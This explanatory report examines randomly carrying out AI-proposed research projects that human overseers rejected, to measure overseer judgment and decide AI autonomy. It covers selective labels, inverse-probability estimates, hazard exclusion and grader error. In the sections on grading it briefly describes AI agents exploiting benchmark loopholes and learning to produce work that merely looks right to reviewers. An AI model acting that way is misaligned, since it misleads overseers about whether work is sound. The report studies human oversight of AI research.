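# Randomly approving rejected AI research proposals: what it measures, what it costs and what must be left out

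## Background: why the results of rejected proposals are missing

When an AI system proposes research projects, an overseer (the person or group who makes the decision) approves some and rejects the rest. Only approved projects produce results, so a laboratory finds out when its overseers approve a project that fails, but not when they reject one that would have worked. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, and it also occurs in bail and lending decisions. Under random approval, the laboratory checks its overseers' decisions by carrying out a randomly drawn share of the rejected proposals to learn their results.

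### Who proposes and who decides

In late 2026, people at the leading laboratories still choose which research ideas to pursue, while AI systems do a growing share of the work around that choice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, states that people "judge which ideas and results to pursue", and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the company's coding agents write. Two months later, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quoted the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, states that the human advantage, for now, is research taste, which means choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The two companies agree, though each is describing itself. One reason the choice is getting harder,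 according to Anthropic, is that staff working with its models now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

Models seem to be better at designing experiments for a given problem than at choosing an approach. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and measured how efficiently they designed experiments to solve it. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was an estimated 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the human expert baseline. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. However, this comparison counts a good idea as a miss if no human group pursued it.

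### What a track record is for

Organizations usually extend autonomy based on past work. Anthropic describes doing this with its own employees, who start with tasks that someone else has specified, later receive a goal and design the approach themselves, and at the most senior levels decide which problems deserve attention. For AI agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that several sources now favor graduated autonomy, in which operators choose the kind of human oversight according to the length and stakes of the task. A laboratory applying this to research would look at the measured success rate of an AI system's proposals and, if it were high enough, might let the system start small projects without asking.

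Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals in one quarter. Overseers reject 800 and approve 200, of which 80 succeed. The track record is 80 out of 200, or 40%.

That is the wrong number for the decision about autonomy, because a system that no longer has to ask will also carry out proposals that the overseers would have stopped. The laboratory therefore needs to know how the 800 rejected proposals would have fared, but it has no results for them. If all 800 would have failed, every rejection was right and the system's success rate across all its proposals is 8%. If all 800 would have succeeded, every rejection was wrong and the rate is 88%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 80 recorded successes are equally compatible with both.

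Overseers whose managers judge them on the 40% figure can also easily raise it by approving only the safest projects, and the good ideas they reject as a result don't lower it.

Real records include results only for the ideas that were run. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes an automated research system in which about 355 ideas entered the queue for experiments after several models had reviewed and filtered them. The system ran roughly 22 of them and validated about 14, a success rate of about 64%. That rate provides very little evidence about how the other 333 or so would have done.

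Laboratories generally cannot carry out every proposal, so the results of rejected ones are missing. *AIM* (2026), which treats idea selection as a budgeting problem, explains that each idea has to be turned into working code, which then costs money to run and verify. Most of that money would go on failures. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes trying about ten ideas for each starting paper to get one that worked, and cites another project in which about 5,000 ideas led to 21 genuine advances.

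Anthropic has tried to compare human and AI judgment with fewer resources. Its staff picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had suggested the better step. The best model won 64% of these comparisons in April 2026. On another 127 moments, where the human's move had been strong, the models won only about 20%, so the result depends heavily on which moments are picked. Nobody carried out the steps that the models suggested, so the judge's verdicts compared the known outcome of the human's step with a guess about the model's.

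### Selective labels

A lender can find out whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls facing this problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. Human loan officers had made all the past decisions. If the algorithm rejected an applicant whom an officer had approved, the company could check that decision against the repayment data. But it couldn't check the algorithm's decision to approve someone an officer had rejected, because that loan was never made.

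An *outcome label* is the recorded result of a finished case, such as repaid or defaulted for a loan, or success or failure for a research project. Labels are selective when they exist only for cases that a decision-maker approved. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). Its main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. The same problem occurs in intensive care. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can say whether they would have recovered, in many cases because doctors withdrew or limited life support first.

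Collecting more approved cases does not show how often rejected proposals would have succeeded. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, point out that as the sample grows, an error rate computed on labeled cases converges to the true rate among labeled cases, which generally differs from the rate in the whole population. With ten more quarters of approvals, the laboratory could measure the 40% success rate of approved proposals very precisely, but it would still know nothing about the success rate of rejected ones.

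The usual next idea is to adjust for the differences between approved and rejected cases. This works if the data include everything that influenced the decision and also bears on the outcome. Data on human decisions rarely do. A loan officer reacts to how an applicant comes across in the interview, and a senior researcher may reject a proposal because it resembles something that failed years ago, without recording the reason. Two proposals that look identical in the database can therefore have quite different prospects, and the overseer may have known it.

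Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way around this called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. It starts with the cases that the most lenient judge released and uses the algorithm to remove the riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares the remaining failures with the stricter judge's, without guessing at missing outcomes. A laboratory whose overseers differ in strictness and receive comparable batches of proposals could do something similar with its existing records. But the method covers only proposals that the most lenient overseer approved. If that person approves 30% of proposals, the results of the other 70% remain unknown.

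Another option is to ask experts what would have happened. Shen and colleagues had assessments from three to five specialists for each uncertain patient, and they treat these as evidence of what experts believe, not as the true outcomes. This approach looks less promising for research ideas. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) cites evidence that ideas which AI judges rate as more novel tend to fare worse in hindsight. Most research has no complete table of results to check ideas against, but the paper avoids the problem by restricting the AI's hypotheses to claims about two benchmarks that have one. Anyone can then look up whether a hypothesis is true, even if it was not selected.

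Proposal review has one advantage over medicine, because somebody can usually still carry out a rejected proposal later. Once doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, they can't go back and see what would have happened if they had continued it.

### Random approval and its terms

Suppose the laboratory randomly picks 40 of the 800 rejected proposals and carries them out, and 6 succeed.

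| Group | Proposals | Carried out | Succeeded | Success rate of those carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by overseers | 200 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Rejected by overseers | 800 | 40, drawn at random | 6 | 15% |

Each of the 800 rejected proposals had the same known chance of being among the 40 drawn, 5%, fixed before the draw. This is its *approval probability*. It lets each drawn project stand for 20 rejected ones (a method called inverse-probability weighting), which suggests that about 120 of the 800 would have succeeded. The figure is rough because 40 projects are a small sample. Taken at face value, it lowers the system's success rate over everything it proposed to about 20%, half of what the track record suggested, because the track record also reflected the overseers' selection. It also means that the overseers rejected more proposals that would have succeeded (about 120) than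 they approved (80), even though they clearly can tell better proposals from worse ones. That need not be a failing on their part, since they would have had to pay for all 800 projects to get the 120 successes.

If overseers picked the 40 proposals themselves instead of drawing them at random, they would naturally choose the near misses, and the results would reveal little about the proposals they had dismissed out of hand. A random draw provides, for a small sample of the rejected proposals, the results that would exist for all of them if every proposal were approved. This works even when nobody knows why the overseers rejected them.

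Random approval requires that the drawn projects get a fair try. The framework that D'Amour explains assumes that an outcome depends on whether a case is approved, not on how it came to be approved. This assumption could easily fail in a laboratory. A team that knows its project was originally rejected may give it less time or make fewer attempts to fix bugs, and the resulting failure will look like evidence that the overseers were right. Hiding a project's origin from the people who carry it out and those who grade it would reduce the problem.

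Some rejected proposals should not enter the draw because carrying them out could do serious harm. *Hazard exclusion* means giving such a proposal an approval probability of zero. The remaining rejected proposals are *eligible*. In the basic example, the laboratory excludes nothing, so all 800 are eligible, which is optimistic. Exclusion also limits the correction for selective labels, which relies on a condition that Chen and colleagues call overlap: practically every kind of case must have some chance of receiving a label. Excluded proposals have no chance, so a draw of any size gives no direct information about them.

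Chen and colleagues also point to research in which the decision-maker can collect missing labels by approving cases it would otherwise refuse. The decision-maker chooses between *exploration*, spending resources to learn which options are good, and *exploitation*, spending them on the options it already believes to be best. Running the 40 drawn projects is exploration. Spending the same compute on the 40 proposals that overseers would have approved next would probably have produced more than 6 successes but much less knowledge about the other 760.

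### Whether anyone has tried it

Searches of research preprints up to December 2026 found no report of a trial in which randomly chosen AI proposals went ahead after human overseers had rejected them. A company could be running one internally, and someone may have proposed the idea outside the research literature.

The closest proposal is in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a predictor that uses little compute to decide which computations a more compute-intensive AI system should carry out. The predictor learns only from the computations it let through, which the paper calls "a biased sample of its own choosing". The proposed remedy is to audit some of the suppressed candidates at a known rate, which is effectively random approval. But in this scheme a program makes the decisions, and most of what it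 rejects is small, such as a training prompt or a call to a software tool, so a wasted audit uses far fewer resources than a wasted research project.

The closest experiment is a pilot that *CodeScientist* (2025) reports in passing. The CodeScientist system turns research ideas into code and runs the experiments, normally after a person selects the ideas. In the pilot, it ran 100 ideas with no human input, and 2 led to candidate discoveries that passed an internal review. On a benchmark of 50 pre-filtered ideas, run without expert comments, it found 4. The difference between 8% and 2% suggests that the filter helped, although with counts this small, one or two lucky results would change the comparison considerably. The pilot doesn't show how rejected ideas performed, because nobody recorded which of the 100 a person would have turned down. Recording a human verdict on every idea before the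 run would have made the pilot a test of the overseers' judgment.

For now, the case for random approval in AI research has to rest on statistical theory, experience in other fields that approve some rejected cases at random, and separate studies of how well people and models judge research ideas and what happens when someone carries them out.

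## Statistical theory: what a random draw of rejected proposals can show

In the basic example, 6 of the 40 randomly approved projects succeeded, which gives an estimate of about 120 successes among all 800 rejected proposals. This calculation uses the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952 and survey researchers still use.

### The Horvitz-Thompson estimate

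Number the rejected proposals from 1 to $N$. Let $y_i$ equal 1 if proposal $i$ would succeed when carried out, and 0 if it would fail. The laboratory wants the total $T = \sum y_i$, which is the number of successes its overseers turned down. It gives each proposal an approval probability $\pi_i$ and makes the draw. Let $s_i$ equal 1 if the draw picks proposal $i$, and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

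$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s_i}{\pi_i}\, y_i$$

Proposals that are not drawn add zero to the sum, so the laboratory needs $y_i$ only for the projects it carried out.

An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible draws equals the true value. Only $s_i$ varies between draws, and it equals 1 with probability $\pi_i$. A proposal that would succeed therefore contributes $1/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and 0 otherwise, which averages to $\pi_i \times 1/\pi_i = 1$. A proposal that would fail always contributes 0, so the average contributions sum to exactly $T$. *Exponential inequalities for sampling designs* (2020) calls this property design-unbiasedness, because it comes from the design of the draw and needs no theory about which proposals succeed. The laboratory must know every $\pi_i$, and none can be zero. Hazard exclusion breaks the second condition because excluded proposals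 have $\pi_i = 0$.

When every rejected proposal has the same chance of random approval, as in the basic example, the formula counts each success among those drawn as 1/0.05 = 20. The 200 proposals that the overseers approved all went ahead, so each success among them counts once. The estimated success rate over everything the system proposed is therefore (80 + 120) / 1,000, or 20%.

A laboratory that added the random approvals to its usual project database would calculate a success rate of 36% (86 of 240 finished projects). This is too high because normally approved proposals make up 83% of the finished projects but only 20% of everything the system proposed. To avoid this mistake, the laboratory has to record each project's approval probability with its result.

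The laboratory may not want to give every rejected proposal the same probability of being drawn. Near misses probably succeed more often than proposals the overseers dismissed outright, so running them wastes less compute. In one variant, the laboratory sorts the 800 rejected proposals into two groups and draws 20 from each.

| Group | Rejected | Drawn | Approval probability | Each success counts as | Successes | Estimated successes in the group |
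|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 200 | 20 | 10% | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Dismissed outright | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 30 | 2 | 60 |

The raw success rate is 8 in 40, or 20%, but the weighted estimate is 120 in 800, or 15%. With the weights applied, an estimated half of the missed successes are among the proposals that overseers dismissed outright, although only two of the eight successes in the draw came from that group.

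Very unequal probabilities make the estimate unstable. If a proposal with a 0.5% probability of approval were drawn and succeeded, it would add 200 to the estimated total. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (Zong, Zhu and Zou, 2018) replaces the smallest probabilities in the formula with a threshold value, which introduces a small bias but makes the estimate more accurate overall. A laboratory that sets its own probabilities can avoid most of the problem by not making any of them that small.

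A laboratory could draw a fixed number of proposals or flip a weighted coin for each one, but with coin flips the number of projects would vary. With a 5% chance for each of 800 proposals, the number would average 40 but could easily be anywhere from 28 to 52, which is awkward for a fixed compute budget. This variation also adds noise to the estimate. If all 800 proposals would succeed, a draw of exactly 40 would always give the correct answer of 800, whereas the coin-flip estimate would typically miss by more than 100. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) shows that a fixed-size draw can also use unequal probabilities, and that in large samples it is never less precise than coin flips with the same probabilities. A laboratory that has already used coin flips can divide by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of proposals. This Hájek estimate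 is slightly biased but often has a smaller error, according to *Worth Weighting?* (2017).

Forecasts can reduce the noise further. An AI model first predicts each rejected proposal's chance of success. The laboratory adds up these predictions and uses the random approvals only to correct the total. Suppose the predictions add up to 160 successes across all 800 proposals and to 8 across the 40 drawn, of which 6 succeeded. The predictions were too high by 2 in the sample, which scales up to 40 across all 800, so the corrected estimate is 120. As Skalnes and Oberst explain, this amounts to applying the Horvitz-Thompson formula to the forecast errors. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the forecasts are poor, as long as the model makes them without seeing the results. Forecasts that explained a fifth of the variation in outcomes would make 40 projects about as informative as 50 without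 forecasts, but bad forecasts can add noise.

### How much 40 projects can show

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many possible draws, but the laboratory makes only one. A different 40 projects from the same 800 might have produced 3 successes, or 10. With 6 successes in 40 projects, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 29%, which means between 56 and 232 successes among the 800 rejected proposals. Adding the 80 successes among approved proposals puts the system's overall success rate between about 14% and 31%.

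The range is wide, but even its upper end, 31%, is well below the 40% track record. The laboratory can therefore be fairly confident that the track record overstates how well the system would do without its overseers. It can't be confident that the overseers rejected more successes than they approved, because the low estimate of rejected successes, 56, is below the 80 they approved.

A small draw can also refute extreme claims. If the overseers were right in claiming that no more than 1 in 100 of the proposals they reject would succeed, the probability of 6 or more successes in a draw of 40 would be at most about three in a million.

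Getting a precise rate takes many more projects. To estimate a success rate near 15% to within 5 percentage points, the laboratory needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.15 \times 0.85}{0.05^2} \approx 196$$

projects, nearly five times as many as in the example. (If they all come from one batch of 800, about 158 are enough, because the sample then covers a substantial part of the batch.) The laboratory could also reach 196 by combining five quarters of 40 draws each. But developers now replace their models within months, so the combined rate would describe a mixture of systems, some of which nobody uses any more.

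Rare successes are even harder to measure. If 1 in 100 rejected proposals would succeed, a sample of 40 will contain no successes about two times in three, since 0.99 to the power of 40 is 0.67. Finding none is weak evidence that there are none, because the true rate could still be as high as 7%. The laboratory would need about 300 projects to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. If one did appear among the 40, the laboratory would estimate 20 missed successes when the true number was 8. Real rates can be lower than 1%. The project that obtained 21 genuine advances from about 5,000 ideas had a rate of 0.4%. At that rate, 40 random draws would include no successes about 85% of the time.

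This is a serious limitation in research, because a few large successes usually account for most of the value. Suppose that in a batch of 800 rejected proposals, 119 would each produce a result worth 1 unit and one would produce a breakthrough worth 1,000, for a total of 1,119. With an approval probability of 5%, nineteen draws in twenty miss the breakthrough and give an estimated total of about 119. In the remaining draws, the breakthrough is counted 20 times and the estimate exceeds 20,000. The estimates average out to the true total across draws, but no single estimate is close to it.

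Random approval is thus much better at measuring how often overseers reject proposals that would succeed than at measuring how much value those rejections lose. The laboratory could assign higher approval probabilities to proposals with a large possible payoff, so that each success among them gets less weight in the estimate. That helps only if somebody can recognize the potential of a proposal that the overseers have rejected.

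### Conditions for a valid estimate

Overseers have to approve or reject each proposal before the draw. If they already knew which proposals the draw had picked, they could reject a good one knowing it would go ahead anyway. The rejected group would then contain proposals they would normally have approved, and the estimate would make their judgment look worse than it is.

The laboratory has to log each approval probability and then carry out every project the draw picks. If a manager cancels 10 of the 40 projects because they look hopeless, the other 30 are no longer a random sample. If 6 of those 30 succeed, the success rate for the full sample could be between 15%, if all the cancelled projects would have failed, and 40%, if they would all have succeeded. Sampling error adds further uncertainty to any estimate for the whole pool of rejected proposals.

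Wang and colleagues propose a scheme for auditing a program's rejections in which the audit rate must not depend on the program's own scores. The Horvitz-Thompson formula would still work if the rate did depend on them, as long as every candidate's audit probability were known and above zero. But a rate that falls as the score falls can be close to zero for the candidates the program rates lowest, and nobody would then find out if those scores were wrong.

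To get a fair try, drawn projects need the same resources they would have had if overseers had approved them. This requirement rests on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which Aronow, Jang and Offer-Westort (2025) examine in *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach*. One half of the assumption is that the treatment has no hidden versions. Running a project with a full compute budget and running it on leftover chips are two versions of the treatment, and they can have different outcomes.

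The other half of the assumption is that cases don't affect one another. In an example from Aronow and colleagues, a researcher surveys three of ten historical rebel groups in Colombia, and the number of members reported for one group must not depend on which other groups the researcher visits. In a laboratory, 40 extra projects may cause little disruption, but 800 would compete for the same staff and chips, and several might solve the same problem, so that only the first added anything. Aronow and colleagues show that when cases do affect one another, an estimate can still describe what happens under the design the researchers used, but it doesn't carry over to a different one. A laboratory deciding how much autonomy to give an AI system therefore can't assume that a 15% success rate among 40 randomly approved projects would hold if the system carried out all 800.

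Finally, hiding the draw from graders is important because, with a 5% approval probability, each doubtful case that a grader resolves against a drawn project lowers the estimate by 20 successes.

### Methods that avoid randomizing

Random approval uses compute on projects that will mostly fail, so a laboratory might prefer to estimate the outcomes of rejected proposals from existing records. Several methods do this, but each relies on an assumption about those proposals instead of a random draw.

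One method relies on agreement among experts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses data on 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county could see whether a child was later placed outside the home only if a worker had opened an investigation. The researchers trained a model to predict the workers' decisions. When the model gave a case less than a 5% chance of investigation, they recorded the outcome as negative, assuming that experts are right when they consistently dismiss a kind of case.

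On the real data this made little difference to measured performance, partly because the model could confidently predict few of the dismissals. It helped considerably on partly simulated data, but the researchers had constructed those data so that the confident dismissals were correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can also come from shared misconceptions. That problem nearly rules out the method for a laboratory, because it would record every unanimous rejection as correct, and mistaken unanimous rejections are among the errors that random approval is meant to find.

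A second method uses differences in strictness between overseers. Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of cases to decision-makers as a natural experiment. Suppose a strict overseer and a lenient one each receive 100 comparable proposals. The strict one approves 10, of which 6 succeed, and the lenient one approves 30, of which 12 succeed. The lenient overseer's 20 extra approvals brought 6 extra successes, a rate of 30%. Under their assumptions, this 30% is the success rate for all proposals, including those that both overseers would reject.

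Some of those assumptions are reasonable, namely that cases reach overseers more or less at random, that the overseers differ in strictness, and that the choice of overseer does not affect the result in any other way. The demanding assumption is that no unrecorded feature of a proposal is linked both to its chance of success and to how much the overseers differ over it. Proposals that divide overseers are probably better than those that everyone rejects, in which case 30% is too high. Chen and colleagues describe the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong and derive bounds for cases where those conditions fail. The simplest bounds in this example use only the lenient overseer's 100 proposals. Of these, 12 succeeded and the outcomes of 70 are unknown, so the true rate is between 12% and 82%.

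A third method, which lenders call reject inference, extrapolates from approved cases to rejected ones. Lenders train a model on applicants who received loans and use it to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) use a version of this in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. Like any adjustment for recorded differences, the method fails if overseers noticed something relevant that the database lacks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who see more than the recorded data and obtains only a range of possible answers for that case. It gets a single answer only by assuming that nothing relevant is missing from the data and that overlap holds.

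A laboratory can't check any of these assumptions using approved proposals alone, because they concern the rejected ones. But it could use extrapolation to make forecasts for all 800 proposals, then correct them with the results of the 40 randomly approved projects. If the correction stayed small quarter after quarter, the laboratory would have grounds for relying more on the forecasts and drawing fewer projects.

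### Whether the labels are right

Random approval changes which proposals get outcome labels, but it doesn't make those labels more accurate. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, use university admissions to separate these two problems. A university sees grades only for the students it admits, which is selection bias. Grades are also an imperfect measure of a student's potential, and discrimination may distort them, which is label bias. Inverse probability weighting corrects selection bias but not label bias.

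Grading errors can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose none of the 800 rejected proposals would succeed, but graders mistakenly pass one failed project in ten. A random draw of 40 will then produce about 4 recorded successes, which scales up to an estimate of 80 among all 800. A larger draw would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the grading error.

How far a laboratory can trust its graders depends on the type of research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research into three types according to how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, evaluators check whether a clear metric, such as how accurately a model predicts text, has improved. In normal science, they make fuzzier judgments about whether an experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits the other evidence, but further experiments and mathematical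 checks can correct their mistakes. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much by the time somebody has to judge the work, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He doesn't include Einstein's theory of relativity, although it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

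Alignment research tries to make AI systems safe and get them to reliably do what people intend. Some of this work is empirical, such as training a model to write insecure code and then measuring whether it misbehaves in other ways. The field also includes conceptual work, such as formalizing the idea of an agent or building an overall argument that a system is safe. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating empirical science but a weak one for conceptual research, because disagreements there are widespread and long-lasting.

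A conceptual project ends in an argument instead of a measurement, so a grader has to judge it, and that grader probably has much the same training and tastes as the overseers who rejected the proposal. A 15% success rate among such projects might mostly reflect how often people in the laboratory change their minds after seeing an idea worked out in full. An empirical project, by contrast, can produce a result that neither the overseers nor the graders expected.

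Empirical work still requires judgment, because an experiment can run correctly and repeatedly while measuring something other than what its designers intended. Graders can usually confirm a flaw once someone points it out, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a project has no flaws left.

### The argument that errors are systematic

Random mistakes by graders would matter less if false passes and false failures roughly cancelled out. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that they won't in automated alignment research. It argues that even if AI agents don't deliberately sabotage the research, automating it could lead people to believe that a dangerous system is safe.

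Researchers can't safely test a highly capable AI by putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does, so they have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about behavior that matters. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one with no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the agents learn to produce work that looks right to people, and the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

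Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent testing a model for deceptive behavior might choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share errors, so ten papers that seem to support the same conclusion independently may all depend on one false assumption.

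Bowkis and colleagues mainly discuss overall assessments of whether the next AI system is safe, but they also list steering research, including judging which directions are worth pursuing, as a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Overseers make this kind of judgment when they approve or reject proposals. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the original decision and the final grade can be wrong for the same reason, and comparing them won't expose the error.

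Shared errors also make the confidence interval less reliable. The range from 7% to 29% accounts only for chance in which proposals were drawn and assumes that all 40 labels are correct. If 4 of the 6 successes depended on the same benchmark and it turned out to have a loophole, the estimate would fall from 120 missed successes to 40, which is below the interval. AI agents sometimes find and exploit such loopholes.

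The comparison between approved and rejected proposals might still be valid if graders were equally lenient toward both, but equal leniency seems doubtful. Qualities that make a proposal persuasive to overseers may also make the finished work persuasive to graders, whether or not the work is sound. The 40% success rate of approved projects would then be more inflated than the 15% rate of rejected ones, and the overseers would appear better at choosing proposals than they are.

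Bowkis and colleagues accept that most fields of science correct their mistakes over time. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light until experiments and a better theory eventually led them to abandon it. But they worry that an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. A single randomly approved project rarely matters that much, and the laboratory can grade it again a year later, once others have tried to build on it. But the laboratory may not wait that long if it uses the estimate to decide how much autonomy to give an AI system.

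Carlsmith replies that researchers can study evaluation itself empirically, and could do a great deal of this once AI can automate empirical work. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can reproduce those results with the model's help. They could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps reviewers find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, using research completed after a model's training cutoff. They are less hopeful about the available tools, because existing methods for splitting a hard judgment into easier ones don't yet have a good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated. Carlsmith also considers it an open question how far such methods will go.

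A laboratory can use the same idea to correct for labelling errors, by mixing projects whose true outcomes it already knows into the graders' work and counting the mistakes. Suppose the graders pass 10% of failed projects and fail 20% of successful ones. If the true success rate is $p$, they will record successes at a rate of $0.8p + 0.1(1-p)$. Setting this equal to the observed 15% gives $p \approx 7\%$, which lowers the estimate of missed successes from 120 to about 57.

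This correction is only as good as the test projects. Where a later experiment or a proof has settled the outcome, the laboratory can measure its graders' error rates directly. For conceptual work it would have to rely largely on mistakes that people thought to plant, but Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors that people wouldn't think of. The laboratory would do better to report a separate success rate for each kind of project than a single combined rate.

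## Statistical theory: how leaving out hazardous proposals biases the record

The estimate of 120 missed successes depends on the laboratory being able to draw any of the 800 rejected proposals. Suppose it decides that 160 of them are too dangerous to approve by lottery. It sets their approval probability to zero and draws its 40 projects from the other 640. If 6 succeed, as before, each now stands for 16 proposals, so the laboratory estimates that about 96 of the 640 would have succeeded. The draw provides no results for the 160 it excluded.

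### Why a larger draw doesn't help

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) distinguishes practical from structural violations of overlap. In a practical violation, some cases have a tiny but positive chance of treatment, which makes estimates noisy, though a larger sample reduces the noise. In a structural violation, the chance is exactly zero, and no amount of data can determine the effect. A laboratory that excludes hazardous proposals creates a structural violation on purpose. Other fields do the same. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) gives the examples of clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for certain patients and advertising systems that show some ads only when set criteria are met.

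The laboratory cannot detect this from the inverse-probability calculation, because an excluded proposal adds zero to the sum, exactly as if it had been run and had failed.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims calculated the size of the resulting error in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020). They study off-policy evaluation, which uses records from one way of choosing actions (the logging policy) to estimate how well another (the target policy) would do. In the laboratory, the logging policy is the overseers' approvals plus the random draw, and the target policy is an AI system that carries out everything it proposes. An action is unsupported if the logging policy never takes it. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is too low by the expected reward on unsupported actions, with each action counted according to how often the target policy would take it.

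In the example, 160 of the 1,000 proposals are unsupported. If 40% of them would succeed, the missing reward is 0.16 × 40%, or 6.4 percentage points, so the formula gives (80 + 96) / 1,000 = 17.6% instead of the true rate of 24%.

A laboratory that noticed the gap would probably fill it with some assumed success rate. A second result in the same paper covers this case: the bias is then the average error of the assumption over the unsupported actions. For a track record it becomes

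$$\text{bias} = e \times (a - r)$$

where $e$ is the excluded share of all proposals, $a$ is the success rate the laboratory assumes for them, and $r$ is their true success rate. If the laboratory treats the excluded proposals like the eligible ones, $a$ is 15% and the record reads 20%. If the true rate is 40%, the bias is 0.16 × (15% − 40%), or −4 points.

The number of projects drawn does not appear in this formula. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) point out in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that variance falls as the sample grows but bias does not. With 40 draws, chance typically moves the overall rate by about 3.5 points, which is about as large as the 4-point bias. With 160 draws, the effect of chance falls to about 1.6 points, but the bias is still 4 points. If the laboratory ran all 640 eligible proposals, it would have no sampling error but would still report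 20% when the true rate was 24%.

The error can also lead to a wrong choice between systems. In an illustration from Sachdeva and colleagues, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's choices are unsupported, the estimate can miss 0.6 of its losses, making it look as good as the good policy even with unlimited data. An omitted choice counts as zero, the best possible score on this scale, so leaving it out makes the policy look better. In their experiments with image-classification data, naive weighting did far worse when the researchers shifted the rewards to run from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1.

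A laboratory faces both versions of the problem because it also wants to know how often the system's projects cause harm. If it records 1 for an incident and 0 for no incident, the formula counts all 160 excluded proposals as harmless. Leaving them out therefore understates both the system's successes and its dangers.

Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* that when many of the relevant actions are unsupported, existing records generally cannot remove the bias unless a model has already learned the rewards correctly. Their solution is to try the unsupported actions, which the exclusion rule forbids.

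### Worst-case bounds

The laboratory can still work out how wrong the record could be by calculating the overall rate twice, once as if every excluded proposal would fail and once as if every one would succeed. Statisticians call the results Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski, although Susmann and colleagues note that James Robins derived them independently at about the same time.

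| Assumption about the 160 excluded proposals | Successes among them | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All would fail | 0 | 17.6% |
| Same rate as eligible proposals (15%) | 24 | 20.0% |
| Same rate as approved proposals (40%) | 64 | 24.0% |
| All would succeed | 160 | 33.6% |

The extremes are 16 points apart, which is the excluded share of the 1,000 proposals. Susmann and colleagues derive a general version with the same property, so the bounds go from informative to nearly useless as more proposals are excluded.

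These figures leave out sampling error. With 6 successes in 40, the eligible proposals could plausibly contain anywhere from 45 to 186 successes, which widens the range for the overall rate to about 13% to 43%. The upper end was 31% with no exclusions, well below the 40% track record. With 160 exclusions it is above the track record, so without further assumptions the laboratory can't rule out that the system would do just as well without overseers.

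If excluded proposals do no better than approved ones, the top of the range falls from 33.6% to 24%, or to about 33% with sampling error, which is again below the track record. This assumption may be wrong, even though overseers presumably approve the proposals they think most promising. They may have turned down some of the 160 only because of the danger, and those could be at least as promising as anything they approved.

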